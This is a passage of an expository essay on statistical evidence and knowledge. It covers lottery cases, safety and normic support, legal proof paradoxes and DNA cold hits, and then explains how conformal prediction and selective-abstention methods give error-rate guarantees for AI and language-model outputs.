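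In most newspapers, more than one thing may have to go wrong for a misprint to appear, since it has to get past editors and proofreaders. A defender of safety can appeal to this, but it doesn't help with DeRose's newspaper, in which one copy in over a million reverses every score, because Ben could have picked up the bad copy as easily as any other. Enoch and Spectre discuss a similar case from Sosa, in which one of a million telephone advisers is a liar. A caller who reaches an honest adviser seems to learn the answer, even though she could just as easily have reached the liar. Her belief is sensitive, since if the answer had been different she would almost certainly still have reached an honest adviser.

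Relaxing the definition so that a safe belief may be false in a few close worlds would allow the caller to know, but it would also allow Anna to know, because she loses in nearly every close world. Sosa accepts that people may know lottery propositions, but then safety can't explain why they don't. The strict definition also has a problem if every snag counts as distant. Dropping more bags doesn't bring a snag any closer, so the belief that all of ten thousand bags arrived could be safe even if it was probably false.

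Safety also has trouble with the court cases. A witness who is wrong 30 percent of the time makes a mistake in many close worlds, so a verdict that relies on her seems unsafe. In civil cases, Moss requires only knowledge that the bus *probably* belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but that wouldn't by itself distinguish the witness's testimony from the market-share evidence. And whether the market share makes the verdict safe depends on irrelevant details. If the red-bus company had much stricter safety rules, an accident caused by one of its buses might be a distant possibility, yet the evidence against the Blue Bus Company would still look suspect.

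Pardo, who prefers safety to sensitivity, argues that the witness does better than the market share in close worlds. He imagines ten similar accidents, all caused by red buses. A court relying on market share would blame the wrong company all ten times, while a court relying on the witness would do so only about three times. Enoch and Spectre reply that if the Blue Bus Company caused all ten accidents, the court relying on market share would make no mistakes and the court relying on the witness would still make about three. In 100 accidents, 70 of them caused by the Blue Bus Company, each kind of evidence would lead to about 30 mistakes. Pardo's argument works only if we consider just the cases in which the claim is false, as the sensitivity test does.

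Ochoa Echeverria describes a lottery in which winning isn't a close possibility. Every five thousand years, a federation of planets awards one citizen a place in paradise. Each planet produces one digit of the winning number by an enormous and very slow process. One grows fungus on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch happens to look like a digit. A different result would require vast changes over thousands of years, especially if many digits had to be different. Annie holds a losing ticket and believes, based on the odds, that it lost. Her belief is safe, but she still doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost.

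A defender of safety could reply that a tiny change near the start would have been enough, since the fungus might have grown differently if one spore had landed elsewhere. But many events that seem distant would then be close, including a snag in the chute, which tying the bag slightly differently might have caused. Sensitivity gives the expected answer about Annie however distant the possibility of her winning is, because if she had won, she would still believe that she had lost. Nozick's theory combined sensitivity with a condition similar to safety. Requiring both would deny knowledge to Annie, but it would also deny it to the man with the rubbish bag, and the court still couldn't rely on its witness.

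## Normic support and relevant alternatives

If the rubbish bag isn't in the basement, something must have gone wrong on its way down. But if Annie had won her place in paradise, nothing would have gone wrong, however distant that possibility was, because somebody had to win. Smith bases a theory of justified belief on this difference. He set out the theory in 2010 and developed it in his book *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016).

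### What would need explaining

Suppose Ben's newspaper reports a Bulls win although the Bulls lost. There must be some explanation, such as a typing error that the editors missed. Suppose instead that Anna's ticket won. A physicist might be able to explain why the balls fell as they did, but she could do the same for any other number, and Anna's number needs no special explanation.

In Smith's terminology, evidence *normically supports* a claim if it would call for explanation if the claim were false despite the evidence. Ben's newspaper normically supports his belief, but the odds don't normically support Anna's, even in a lottery with a billion tickets. Smith proposes that a belief is justified only if the evidence normically supports it. On this proposal, Anna isn't even justified in believing that her ticket lost, only that it almost certainly did.

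"Normic" comes from "normal", in the sense of needing no explanation rather than happening often. Smith gives the example of Tim, who would always be home by six if roadworks didn't delay him day after day. Tim rarely gets home by six, but in this sense he normally does, because every late arrival has an explanation and an arrival by six wouldn't need one.

The formal version ranks possible worlds by how normal they are instead of how close. Let $N(E)$ be the set of the most normal worlds in which the evidence $E$ is true. Then $E$ normically supports $p$ if and only if $p$ is true in every world in $N(E)$. The worlds in which Anna wins are as normal as those in which anyone else wins, so some of them are in $N(E)$ and her evidence fails the test. The worlds in which Ben's paper misprints the score are less normal than those in which it is right, so his evidence passes.

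Unlike sensitivity and safety, normic support does not require a belief to be true. Smith imagines that Bob watches the draw of a small local lottery on television and hears someone else's number. Bob has won, but the person drawing the ticket hallucinated a different number. Bob can still reasonably say that he lost. On Smith's account, Bob's evidence normically supports this because such a mistake would need explaining.

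This matters for trials because jurors need a standard they can apply without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, prefer Smith's account to sensitivity for this reason. Smith applies the account to legal proof in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). In the prison yard case, the defendant could turn out to be the prisoner who hid without any special explanation. If a clear video showed him attacking the guard, his innocence would need a special explanation, such as tampering with the recording.

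Judges may disagree about what needs explaining. A prejudiced judge might see nothing odd in a woman's giving false testimony, and Schmidt and colleagues don't want his prejudice to make her testimony count for less. They therefore call a combination of facts abnormal when it would be *appropriate* to ask for a further explanation, whatever a particular judge feels. This definition excludes the judge's prejudice but leaves open when asking is appropriate, and Smith doesn't claim to have a full theory of normality either.

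### What the account costs

Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, credit this approach with explaining why lottery beliefs differ from ordinary beliefs based on perception or testimony. But the approach goes further than most people's judgments about Anna. In the survey by Ebert and colleagues, which Smith co-authored, most participants said that Harry was justified in believing he had lost. Smith could reply that "strong evidence" is ambiguous, as he says about Richard Foley's view. Foley thought that the evidence for losing a lottery is as strong as the evidence that a room still has furniture in it half a minute after one has left. The lottery belief may be more probable, but missing furniture would need explaining, unlike a lottery win. Participants may have taken "justified" to mean "very probably right", and that possibility makes the survey hard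 to use as evidence for either side.

Smith also has to say which ordinary beliefs are like beliefs about lotteries. Hawthorne compared the risk of a fatal heart attack to a lottery, and Smith answers that a healthy person's sudden death would need an explanation in a way that her survival wouldn't. The parked car is a harder case, because Vogel thought that a theft, like a lottery win, would be improbable without being abnormal. If Vogel is right, then on Smith's account you aren't justified in believing that your car is where you left it. Smith could say that a theft does need explaining, since a thief must have chosen your car. But he accepts that some ordinary beliefs may exclude possibilities that are unlikely but not abnormal, and he thinks that people should hedge those beliefs.

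DeRose's example of a newspaper with one bad copy seems to be a case of this kind. Somebody has to get that copy, and if Ben did, that would need no special explanation. Smith would probably have to say that Ben should hedge, but DeRose thinks Ben needn't.

If Smith is right, lotteries give much less support to the knowledge norm of assertion. In his argument from Leo's statement, Williamson assumes that any requirement weaker than knowledge would be a probability threshold. A rule that people should assert only what their evidence normically supports would also forbid Leo's statement, and it would allow Ben to report the score even when the paper has misprinted it. It would also forbid "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it lost", because Anna lacks the right support for the first half. The rule is close to Kvanvig's but has the advantage of specifying more fully what kind of justification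 a speaker needs.

### A thousand tickets and fifty guests

If evidence $E$ normically supports each of two claims, it also normically supports their conjunction. This is because if $P$ and $Q$ are each true in every world in $N(E)$, so is $P \land Q$.

Probability above a threshold doesn't carry over in this way. In Kyburg's lottery with 1,000 tickets, each claim that a particular ticket loses meets a threshold of 0.99, but their conjunction doesn't. On Smith's account, none of these claims has normic support. $N(E)$ contains worlds in which ticket 1 wins, worlds in which ticket 2 wins, and so on, so each claim is false in some of the most normal worlds.

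Now suppose the organisers publish a list of 999 losing numbers. A mistake in the list would need explaining, so the list normically supports the claim, for each of those tickets, that it lost. It also supports the conjunction of these claims, and therefore the claim that the remaining ticket won. Smith measures the strength of normic support by how abnormal the world would have to be for a claim to be false despite the evidence, so the conjunction is exactly as well supported as its least supported part, however many parts it has.

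This works well for the lottery but is awkward in other cases. In another of Smith's examples, fifty people have accepted an invitation to dinner, and each is 90 percent likely to come. If any of them stays away, there will be an explanation, such as a cold or a car accident. The host's evidence therefore normically supports the claim that all fifty will come. If their decisions are independent, the probability that they all come is $0.9^{50}$, or about one in two hundred.

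Smith considers two responses. One is to require a reasonably high probability as well as normic support, which means giving up the principle that justification carries over from individual claims to their conjunction. The other is to accept that the host is justified in believing that everybody will come. Smith defends this by pointing out that it would be strange for her to say that Chuck will come, that Barbara will come, and so on for each guest, and then refuse to say that they all will. If she is worried about accidents, she will probably want to hedge about Chuck too.

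The hedged version seems right for someone ordering food, but it doesn't show that a confident host may expect all fifty. She should order for fewer, and saying "Everyone will come" would mislead the caterer. Adding a probability requirement avoids this result, but it also lets someone accept each of many claims and reject their conjunction, which Smith hoped to avoid.

### Ruling out alternatives

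On another approach, a person counts as knowing something only if her evidence rules out the *relevant alternatives*, which are the possibilities of error that she isn't entitled to ignore. A zoo visitor who thinks she is looking at a zebra needs evidence that it isn't an antelope, but on this approach she can usually ignore the possibility that it is a disguised mule.

Roughly, a person's evidence rules out a possibility if they wouldn't have that evidence were the possibility actual. Anna would have had the same odds if she had won, so the odds make a win improbable without ruling it out. Ben's report rules out the possibility that the Bulls lost and the paper printed the result correctly, but it doesn't rule out a misprint. He can therefore know the score only if a misprint isn't a relevant alternative.

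Georgi Gardiner applies this approach to courts in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*. To prove a claim, a party must rule out the relevant possibilities of error, and under a stricter standard of proof, these include possibilities that are more remote. The market share isn't enough because it doesn't rule out the possibility that the bus was red. Moss's account of reasonable doubt has a similar structure.

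The result then depends on what makes an alternative relevant. David Lewis's *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) gives the best-known answer, a set of rules about which possibilities people may properly ignore. They may not ignore what is actually the case, anything they believe or ought to believe, anything they are paying attention to, or any possibility that closely resembles one these rules already forbid them to ignore. The last rule explains the lottery case. Some ticket actually won, and the possibility that Anna's ticket won closely resembles that outcome, so she may not ignore it. The rule also covers DeRose's billionaire case, in which probably no guest holds a winning ticket, because the draw of a guest's number would closely resemble the draw of the number that actually came up.

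The relevant alternatives approach is less successful with newspapers. In DeRose's example, one copy actually is the bad one, and the possibility that Ben has it resembles the actual situation, so by the same reasoning as in the lottery, he can't ignore it. Under the rule about attention, Ben also seems to lose his knowledge as soon as someone mentions ordinary misprints, although he can still properly say that the Bulls won.

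Courts can't use the rule about attention, because a defence lawyer could then prevent a conviction by mentioning an evil twin. A more sensible rule is that a possibility matters only if something in the case gives the jurors reason to take it seriously. The possibility that the bus was red passes this test because red buses use the road, but so does the possibility that a witness known to be wrong 30 percent of the time is mistaken. A defender of the relevant alternatives account could reply that the civil standard allows jurors to ignore such mistakes, but she would then need some reason, other than the verdict she wants, for treating the witness's mistake as more remote than the red bus. Moss's moral reason for keeping exceptions in mind would provide one where a person is on trial, though it seems weaker for a bus company.

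### Doubts about the number

All these accounts take the statistics at face value, but Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, suspect that people don't. In the usual bus case, readers must accept the market share without asking about the timetable, the time of night or whether some companies have more accidents than others, although in practice someone could easily check most of this. The reluctance to hold the company liable may therefore reflect a reasonable doubt about whether the figure applies to this accident.

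They define naked statistical evidence as a single line of evidence that seems to yield a precise and fairly high probability from one statistical model. They call doubt about the model's assumptions *meta-uncertainty*. The model can't measure this doubt because its probabilities already depend on those assumptions. An error-rate guarantee has the same limitation, since its proof usually assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the test questions were equally likely to come in any order.

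Their main example is a murder in San Francisco in 1972. Investigators reopened the case in 2004 and compared DNA from the victim with 338,000 profiles on file. The only match was John Puckett, who was by then seventy-one. An expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million. The jurors also heard that Puckett had lived in the area at the time and had later been convicted of sexual assault, and they found him guilty.

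The expert's figure gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million, but only if the stored sample came from the killer and the laboratory made no mistake. Steele and Colyvan consider a 50 percent chance that the sample was someone else's, which would halve the ratio. If there were 100,000 other possible culprits, each as likely as Puckett to be the killer before the test, the probability that he was the killer would then drop from about 92 to about 85 percent.

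An error that produces a false match can weaken the evidence more. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that a laboratory mix-up would lead to a reported match with an innocent man, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 100,000, however rare his profile was. With the same pool of suspects, the probability of guilt would be at most about one half.

Further evidence helps to the extent that it doesn't share the same weak point. A second laboratory can guard against mistakes in the first, but if both test the same contaminated sample, they will both be wrong. A separate sample from the scene would guard against contamination too, but it wouldn't help if the science behind DNA matching were faulty.

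Steele and Colyvan accept that reasonable estimates of such risks will differ. They consider requiring every reasonable estimate to exceed the legal threshold, which would exclude most verdicts based on a single statistic. They would apply the same caution to a single eyewitness, so they see the difference between witnesses and market shares as one of degree.

This is a good account of real cases such as *Smith*, where nobody knew how many chartered buses used the street. It fits Wells's experiment less well, because his jurors gave about the same probability whichever evidence they read and still reached different verdicts. Steele and Colyvan question whether jurors in such experiments report their own beliefs or merely repeat the figures they have read. That may be right, but the account also explains little about Anna's case. She can be sure that the lottery is fair and has ten million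 tickets, and she still doesn't seem to know. Steele and Colyvan themselves see no reason to expect their treatment to extend easily to the lottery paradox.

### Tyres and hubcaps

Ross, in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* (2021), tests theories of this kind by adding more statistics to the bus case. The Blue Company runs 75 percent of the buses on the route and the Red Company runs the rest. The bus left tyre marks that only one brand of tyre could have made. That brand is on 90 percent of the blue buses and 5 percent of the red ones. The police also find a hubcap in the road, of a kind that 96 percent of the blue buses have and 2 percent of the red ones. If the two features are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was blue are

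$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.96}{0.02} = 3 \times 18 \times 48 = 2592,$$

or about 99.96 percent. Ross finds it hard to accept that the court should leave the victim without compensation, and anyone who still hesitates can add another statistic. Yet each new item counts against the company only because of how common something is in the two fleets. In a criminal version, a recaptured prisoner from the yard also matches the main DNA profile on a knife from the scene, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a random match.

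These are Ross's own judgments, and Wells's jurors gave little weight to tyre tracks alone. But if Ross is right, the statistical nature of the evidence can't be what makes the original bus case objectionable.

Smith's account has trouble here because some red buses have the tyres and some have the hubcap, so one could seemingly just happen to have both. Smith could reply that such a coincidence would need explaining, but he has already rejected a similar reply about lotteries. Many people feel they can know that a woman called Sue won't win a hundred-ticket lottery fifty years running, but not that she will lose a single lottery with $10^{100}$ tickets, even though the two wins are equally likely. Smith attributes this difference in intuition to a bias against seeing patterns as products of chance.

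Schmidt and colleagues find this implausible, because anyone who saw Sue win fifty times should conclude that someone had rigged the draw. They are right about that, since rigging would explain the wins far better than luck even if its prior chance had been only one in a million. But if we already know that every draw is fair, rigging can't explain the wins, and Smith's comparison with the single huge lottery looks correct.

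The relevant-alternatives account does a little better, because the tyre marks and the hubcap rule out most of the red buses, leaving only the roughly one in a thousand that have both features. A defender can say that a court may ignore the possibility of such a bus. But the only reason to ignore it seems to be that it is improbable, and if that is enough, it is hard to see why Anna can't ignore the possibility of a win.

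She might answer that such a red bus may not exist. If the Red Company has 100 buses, five with the tyres and two with the hubcap, the chance that none has both is about 90 percent. In an ordinary lottery, by contrast, some ticket is certain to win. But this can't be the whole answer, because in DeRose's billionaire case the guests don't seem to know that they lost, even though it is 99 percent likely that nobody won.

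Ross thinks sensitivity fails as well, because the evidence would be the same if a red bus had caused the accident. This seems wrong. Most red buses would have left different tyre marks, so the court would probably have had different evidence.

Steele and Colyvan have the most natural explanation of these cases, which is that the added statistics protect the verdict against a mistake in any one of them. If the Blue Company ran only one bus in ten on that road, the tyres and the hubcap would still make the odds 96 to 1 that the bus was blue. If the records about tyres were worthless, the other two figures would make the odds 144 to 1. Ross objects that the cases still seem different when we stipulate that nobody has made a mistake. Steele and Colyvan can reply that readers don't fully accept such stipulations, though this makes their explanation hard to test with imaginary cases.

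Ross's own explanation is psychological. Tyre marks and a lost hubcap make it easy to picture a blue bus crashing, and someone who rejects that story has to imagine several coincidences. The market share provides no story. If this is a bias, perhaps courts should refuse to rely on the larger collection of statistics too. But an eyewitness also provides a vivid story, so anyone who dismisses Ross's judgments on this ground also has to doubt the usual preference for witnesses over statistics, which started the debate.

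### Cold hits

Smith denies that DNA evidence has normic support in cold-hit cases, because someone else might simply have the same profile. In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello argues that if Smith is right, virtually no other evidence used at trial has normic support either. For example, a fingerprint examiner may declare a match without mentioning frequencies, but two people's prints could still be similar enough to mislead her. It would be strange if leaving out the frequencies improved the evidence.

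Schmidt and colleagues defend normic support by disagreeing with Smith about DNA evidence. They discuss Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for a 1977 murder after his DNA matched a sample from the scene. If he left the sample, his DNA profile explains both the sample and his database record. If he didn't, another man must have the same profile, and the match is an extraordinary coincidence. The first explanation is simpler and more coherent. They argue that the best explanation of a body of evidence is also the most normal one, so the match normically supports the claim that Chubbs left the sample.

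This distinguishes DNA from the lottery, because "my ticket lost" doesn't explain the odds. It works less well for Ross's buses. A red bus with the right tyres and hubcap would explain the traces as simply as a blue one, and only its rarity counts against it. The argument also doesn't apply to every DNA match. Schmidt and colleagues exclude a case in which there is still a 5 percent chance that someone else left the sample, because a false match would then be no great coincidence. They reply that probabilities can affect which explanation is best without turning explanation into probability. Even so, the size of a probability now helps determine whether evidence is individualised, which Smith's account was meant to avoid.

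The figures in the Chubbs case also illustrate Steele and Colyvan's worry. Software called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues take 800,000 men as the pool of possible sources and get a probability of more than 99.9999999999 percent that Chubbs left the sample. But the company that first analysed the DNA had put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000. With the same pool, about eighty other men would match, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be little more than 1 percent. Schmidt and colleagues set this discrepancy aside and assume the software was correct. Chubbs's lawyers couldn't easily check, because the company that owned the software treated its code as a trade secret.

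## How an error-rate guarantee is computed

Chubbs's lawyers needed TrueAllele's code to check the program's figure, but developers can compute an error-rate guarantee without looking inside the AI system. They count how often the system makes errors on test questions and use that count to decide how cautious it should be with new ones.

A system can be more cautious by giving a broader answer, such as several possible years or a vaguer statement, or by withholding its answer when its confidence is low. Both methods have proven bounds, but the bounds apply to different error rates, which are easy to confuse.

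### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. To do this, it uses a calibration set, which is a collection of cases with known correct answers. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, developers calibrate a finished system on cases that they didn't use to train it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 cases in its main example.

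Suppose the developers of the bridge system have $n = 999$ questions about dates, and they accept an error rate of $\alpha = 0.05$. They proceed as follows:

1. For each calibration question, they take the probability that the system gave to the correct year and subtract it from 1. This is the question's score, and a high score means that the system gave the truth little chance.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is $1000 \times 0.95 = 950$. Suppose the 950th score is 0.88.
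3. For a new question, they score every possible year in the same way, and the system outputs all the years that score 0.88 or less. These are the years to which it gives a probability of at least 0.12.

If the system gives 1932 a probability of 0.60, 1931 a probability of 0.25 and no other year more than 0.05, it outputs both 1931 and 1932. On an easier question it might output a single year.

The proof that this works assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the new and calibration cases was equally likely. Random draws from one large pool of questions are exchangeable. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores, let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer to the new question, and suppose that no two scores are equal. Let $k$ be the rank from step 2 and $\hat{q}$ the score with that rank.

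By exchangeability, $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. It is at most $\hat{q}$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$. The output contains the correct answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$, so the probability of success is

$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so the probability is also below $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration questions, these limits are 0.950 and 0.951. Since 950 needed no rounding, the probability is exactly 0.950.

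In the proof, the new question is in effect given one of 1,000 lottery tickets, 50 of which stand for a miss. The proof uses no facts about bridges or about how the system arrived at its probabilities.

Adding 1 to $n$ matters most when the calibration set is small. With 19 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 18 cases the rank is still 19, but there is no 19th score, so the developers can guarantee 95 percent only by having the system output every possible year.

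*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) emphasises that the method requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. A bad system gets the same guarantee as a good one but must give longer lists. If a system scored 100 candidate years at random, it would have to list about 95 of them to include the right one 95 percent of the time.

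Exchangeability can fail in ordinary ways. The developers might calibrate on questions about famous bridges while users ask about obscure ones, or the calibration answers might have been in the system's training data, so that it does better on those questions than on new ones. The calculation still produces a threshold, but the proof no longer applies.

Statisticians call the success rate in the proof *marginal coverage*, because it is an average over all cases, easy and hard. It is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 999 independent cases in each set, the success rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a developer with an unlucky set could end up with 94 percent.

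### Deleting claims until the rest is right

Conformal prediction can answer a question about a date with a list of years, but nobody can list every possible biography of a person. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to apply conformal prediction to free text, and later work has built on their method.

A system can make one vague statement instead of listing several possible answers. For example, instead of listing 1931 and 1932 as possible years for a bridge's opening, it could say that the bridge opened in the early 1930s. A vague statement corresponds to a set of more specific statements, each of which entails it, and it is correct if the set contains the truth. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born at Sinking Spring Farm, and it would also be true if he had been born anywhere else in the state.

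For each calibration question, the developers prepare increasingly cautious versions of the system's answer by deleting claims or making them more general. The last version is empty and counts as correct because it makes no claims. The question's score is the lowest level of caution for which the version at that level and all more cautious versions are correct. As before, the threshold is the score of rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the developers cut back every new answer to that level. The same proof applies, because whenever the new question's score is at or below the threshold, the remaining text is correct.

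"Correct" here means that a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports every claim in the text. A biography with one false date counts as an error.

In their experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto only deleted claims. GPT-4 wrote an answer, split it into claims and then wrote five alternative answers. A claim's confidence score was the number of alternatives it appeared in, on the theory that a model tends to vary the details it invents. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a statement that he had been nominated three times for the Governor General's Award. It kept the description of his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

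The claims were checked by hand for the first 50 inputs from each of three data sets. On FActScore, a set of requests for biographies, about a quarter of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 percent while keeping around half of the claims. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, about 75 percent of the original answers were correct. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points on each, and removed about a quarter of the claims on NaturalQuestions and a tenth on MATH.

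The questions were repeatedly split into two halves, one for calibration and one for testing. The average success rate was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Much of that spread probably comes from testing on only 25 questions at a time.

Counting the empty output as correct ensures that every question has at least one correct output, however poor the system is. But it also means that a useless system could meet the guarantee. A system that outputs nothing for 95 percent of questions and answers the rest falsely would satisfy a 5 percent bound. By contrast, with a target of 80 percent, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies but left them informative.

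### Arguments with missing steps

Deleting claims works best when each claim can stand alone. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in which one claim depends on another. GPT-4 writes two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal to find a missing number. The filter deletes the second expression but keeps the line that begins "Setting these equal". Everything that remains is true, but a reader can't follow the argument.

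They therefore define *coherent factuality*, which requires each claim to follow from the question, accepted background facts and the claims before it. A language model draws a graph of which steps depend on which others. If the filter deletes a step, it also deletes every step that depends on it. The developers then calibrate the threshold on the shortened solutions, in which each remaining step still has the steps it depends on.

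On MATH, this method achieved 90 percent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims, and 85 percent coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90 percent of them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets under this stricter standard. But a solution can count as a success even if it stops before it solves the problem. When the target was 90 percent, only 64 percent of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, no more than with the older filter.

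The researchers also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. With a 95 percent target, the error rate fell from 28 percent for the model's original attempts to 10 percent for the completed solutions. When the model completed solutions cut by the older filter, the error rate was 26 percent. The guarantee doesn't extend to the completed solutions, because they contain new text that the calibration didn't cover.

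*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts or rejects whole answers instead of editing them. In the experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the claims in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The system multiplied these ratings to score each answer and kept only the answers that scored above a calibrated threshold. It then picked its output at random from the remaining answers and an explicit abstention, which had a small fixed weight and always counted as factual.

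They tested this on 682 people from FActScore and 500 MATH problems. Both their method and the older filter met the factuality targets. But on MATH, the filter left a great many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 percent. With whole answers, the solutions the system did give became more likely to be complete as the target rose.

The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4, which graded the outputs, gave heavily edited biographies higher marks than refusals. The biographies that the new method did give were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the older filter. The method could still meet its overall target because it sometimes abstained, which counted as a success, but abstaining in some cases doesn't make the biographies users do receive more reliable.

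### Bounding the errors among answers

For that user, the relevant figure is *selective risk*, the error rate among the questions that a system chooses to answer:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{P(\text{the system answers and is wrong})}{P(\text{the system answers})}.$$

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer goes back some sixty years, but *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) was the first paper to develop such a guarantee for deep networks. Its system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise outputs "don't know". The confidence score only has to rank the questions well and doesn't have to be an accurate probability. If it ranks them badly, the system has to withhold more answers.

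Suppose the developers fix the threshold in advance, and the system answers $m$ calibration questions and gets $e$ of them wrong. They want to know how high the true error rate could be without making so few errors surprising. They choose a small probability $\delta$, such as 0.05, and solve for $b$ in

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of at most $e$ errors in $m$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. The solution is an upper limit on the error rate with confidence $1-\delta$. If the system made no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. With 300 answers and 95 percent confidence,

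$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994,$$

or about 1 percent. One can check this by supposing that the true error rate is exactly 1 percent. The chance of 300 correct answers in a row is then $0.99^{300}$, which is just under 5 percent. If the system had made three errors in 300 answers, the upper limit would be about 2.6 percent.

This guarantee has two numbers, the error rate and the confidence. The 95 percent confidence means that if many developers followed the procedure, at most one in twenty would get a system whose true error rate was above its stated limit. A conformal guarantee has only one number because it averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets.

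Only questions the system answers count towards $m$, so a stricter threshold leaves less evidence about the error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a simpler but looser bound for a threshold fixed in advance. After $m$ answers, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To be within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the developers would need 738 answers. If the system answers one question in ten, they would need to collect more than 7,000 questions.

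### Why choosing the threshold needs a correction

Developers don't know the right threshold in advance, so they try several and keep the most permissive one that seems good enough. The more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. Suppose they test 20 thresholds whose true error rates are all too high, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing anyway. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass about 64 percent of the time. Tests on the same questions aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent.

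The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm halves its search range at each step, so with 1,000 calibration questions it tests only ten thresholds, each at $\delta/10$. If the system answers 300 of the questions without an error, the correction raises the upper limit on its error rate from about 1 percent to about 1.75 percent.

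They applied this to a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The network was right about 93.5 percent of the time when it labelled every picture. With a target error rate of 1 percent and 99.9 percent confidence, it labelled 78.6 percent of the test pictures and got 0.92 percent of those labels wrong. With a target of 5 percent, it labelled 96 percent of the test pictures and got 4.9 percent of those labels wrong.

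Similar methods are now used with language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold and selects the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target.

Developers can also choose thresholds on one set of data and test them on another, as *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does. Its method uses one score for whether a question has an answer and another for whether the system's answer is right. The system answers only if both scores pass their thresholds. The developers fix both thresholds before computing the binomial limits on the second set of questions. They then don't need to correct for having searched for thresholds, but they still need to correct for bounding two kinds of error at once.

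The results also show that a guarantee at the desired level may not be available. When the only score used was the one for whether a question had an answer, the upper limit on the rate of wrong answers was at least 31 percent for every model tested. No threshold on that score could meet a stricter target, because the score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Five percent of questions or 12.5 percent of answers

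Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, withholds its answer to 600 and gets 50 of the other 400 wrong.

| | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 50 / 1,000 | 5 percent |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 50 / 400 | 12.5 percent |

The developers could truthfully say that the system gives a wrong answer to at most 5 percent of questions. But if they said that at most 5 percent of its *answers* were wrong, as in the bridge case, their figure would be too low by a factor of two and a half. The conformal guarantees for text bound the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, because an empty answer or an abstention counts as correct.

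We can convert one figure into the other if we know how often the system answers. If it answers a share $r$ of all questions, and answers at most a share $\alpha$ of all questions wrongly, its selective risk is at most $\alpha/r$. The two figures are the same only if the system answers every question. Here the selective risk is at most $0.05/0.4$, or 12.5 percent. To lower it to 5 percent with the system still answering 400 questions, the developers would have to reduce the wrong answers from 50 to 20.

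Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticise earlier work on conformal abstention for bounding the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. They point out that a user can see whether the system has answered, so she needs the probability that it is right given that it has. This is surely the more useful figure for someone about to repeat the answer to somebody else.

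Their method sets the share of questions that the system answers by a conformal threshold, and then uses Bayes' theorem to bound the share of answers that are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{correct}) \times P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{answers})}.$$

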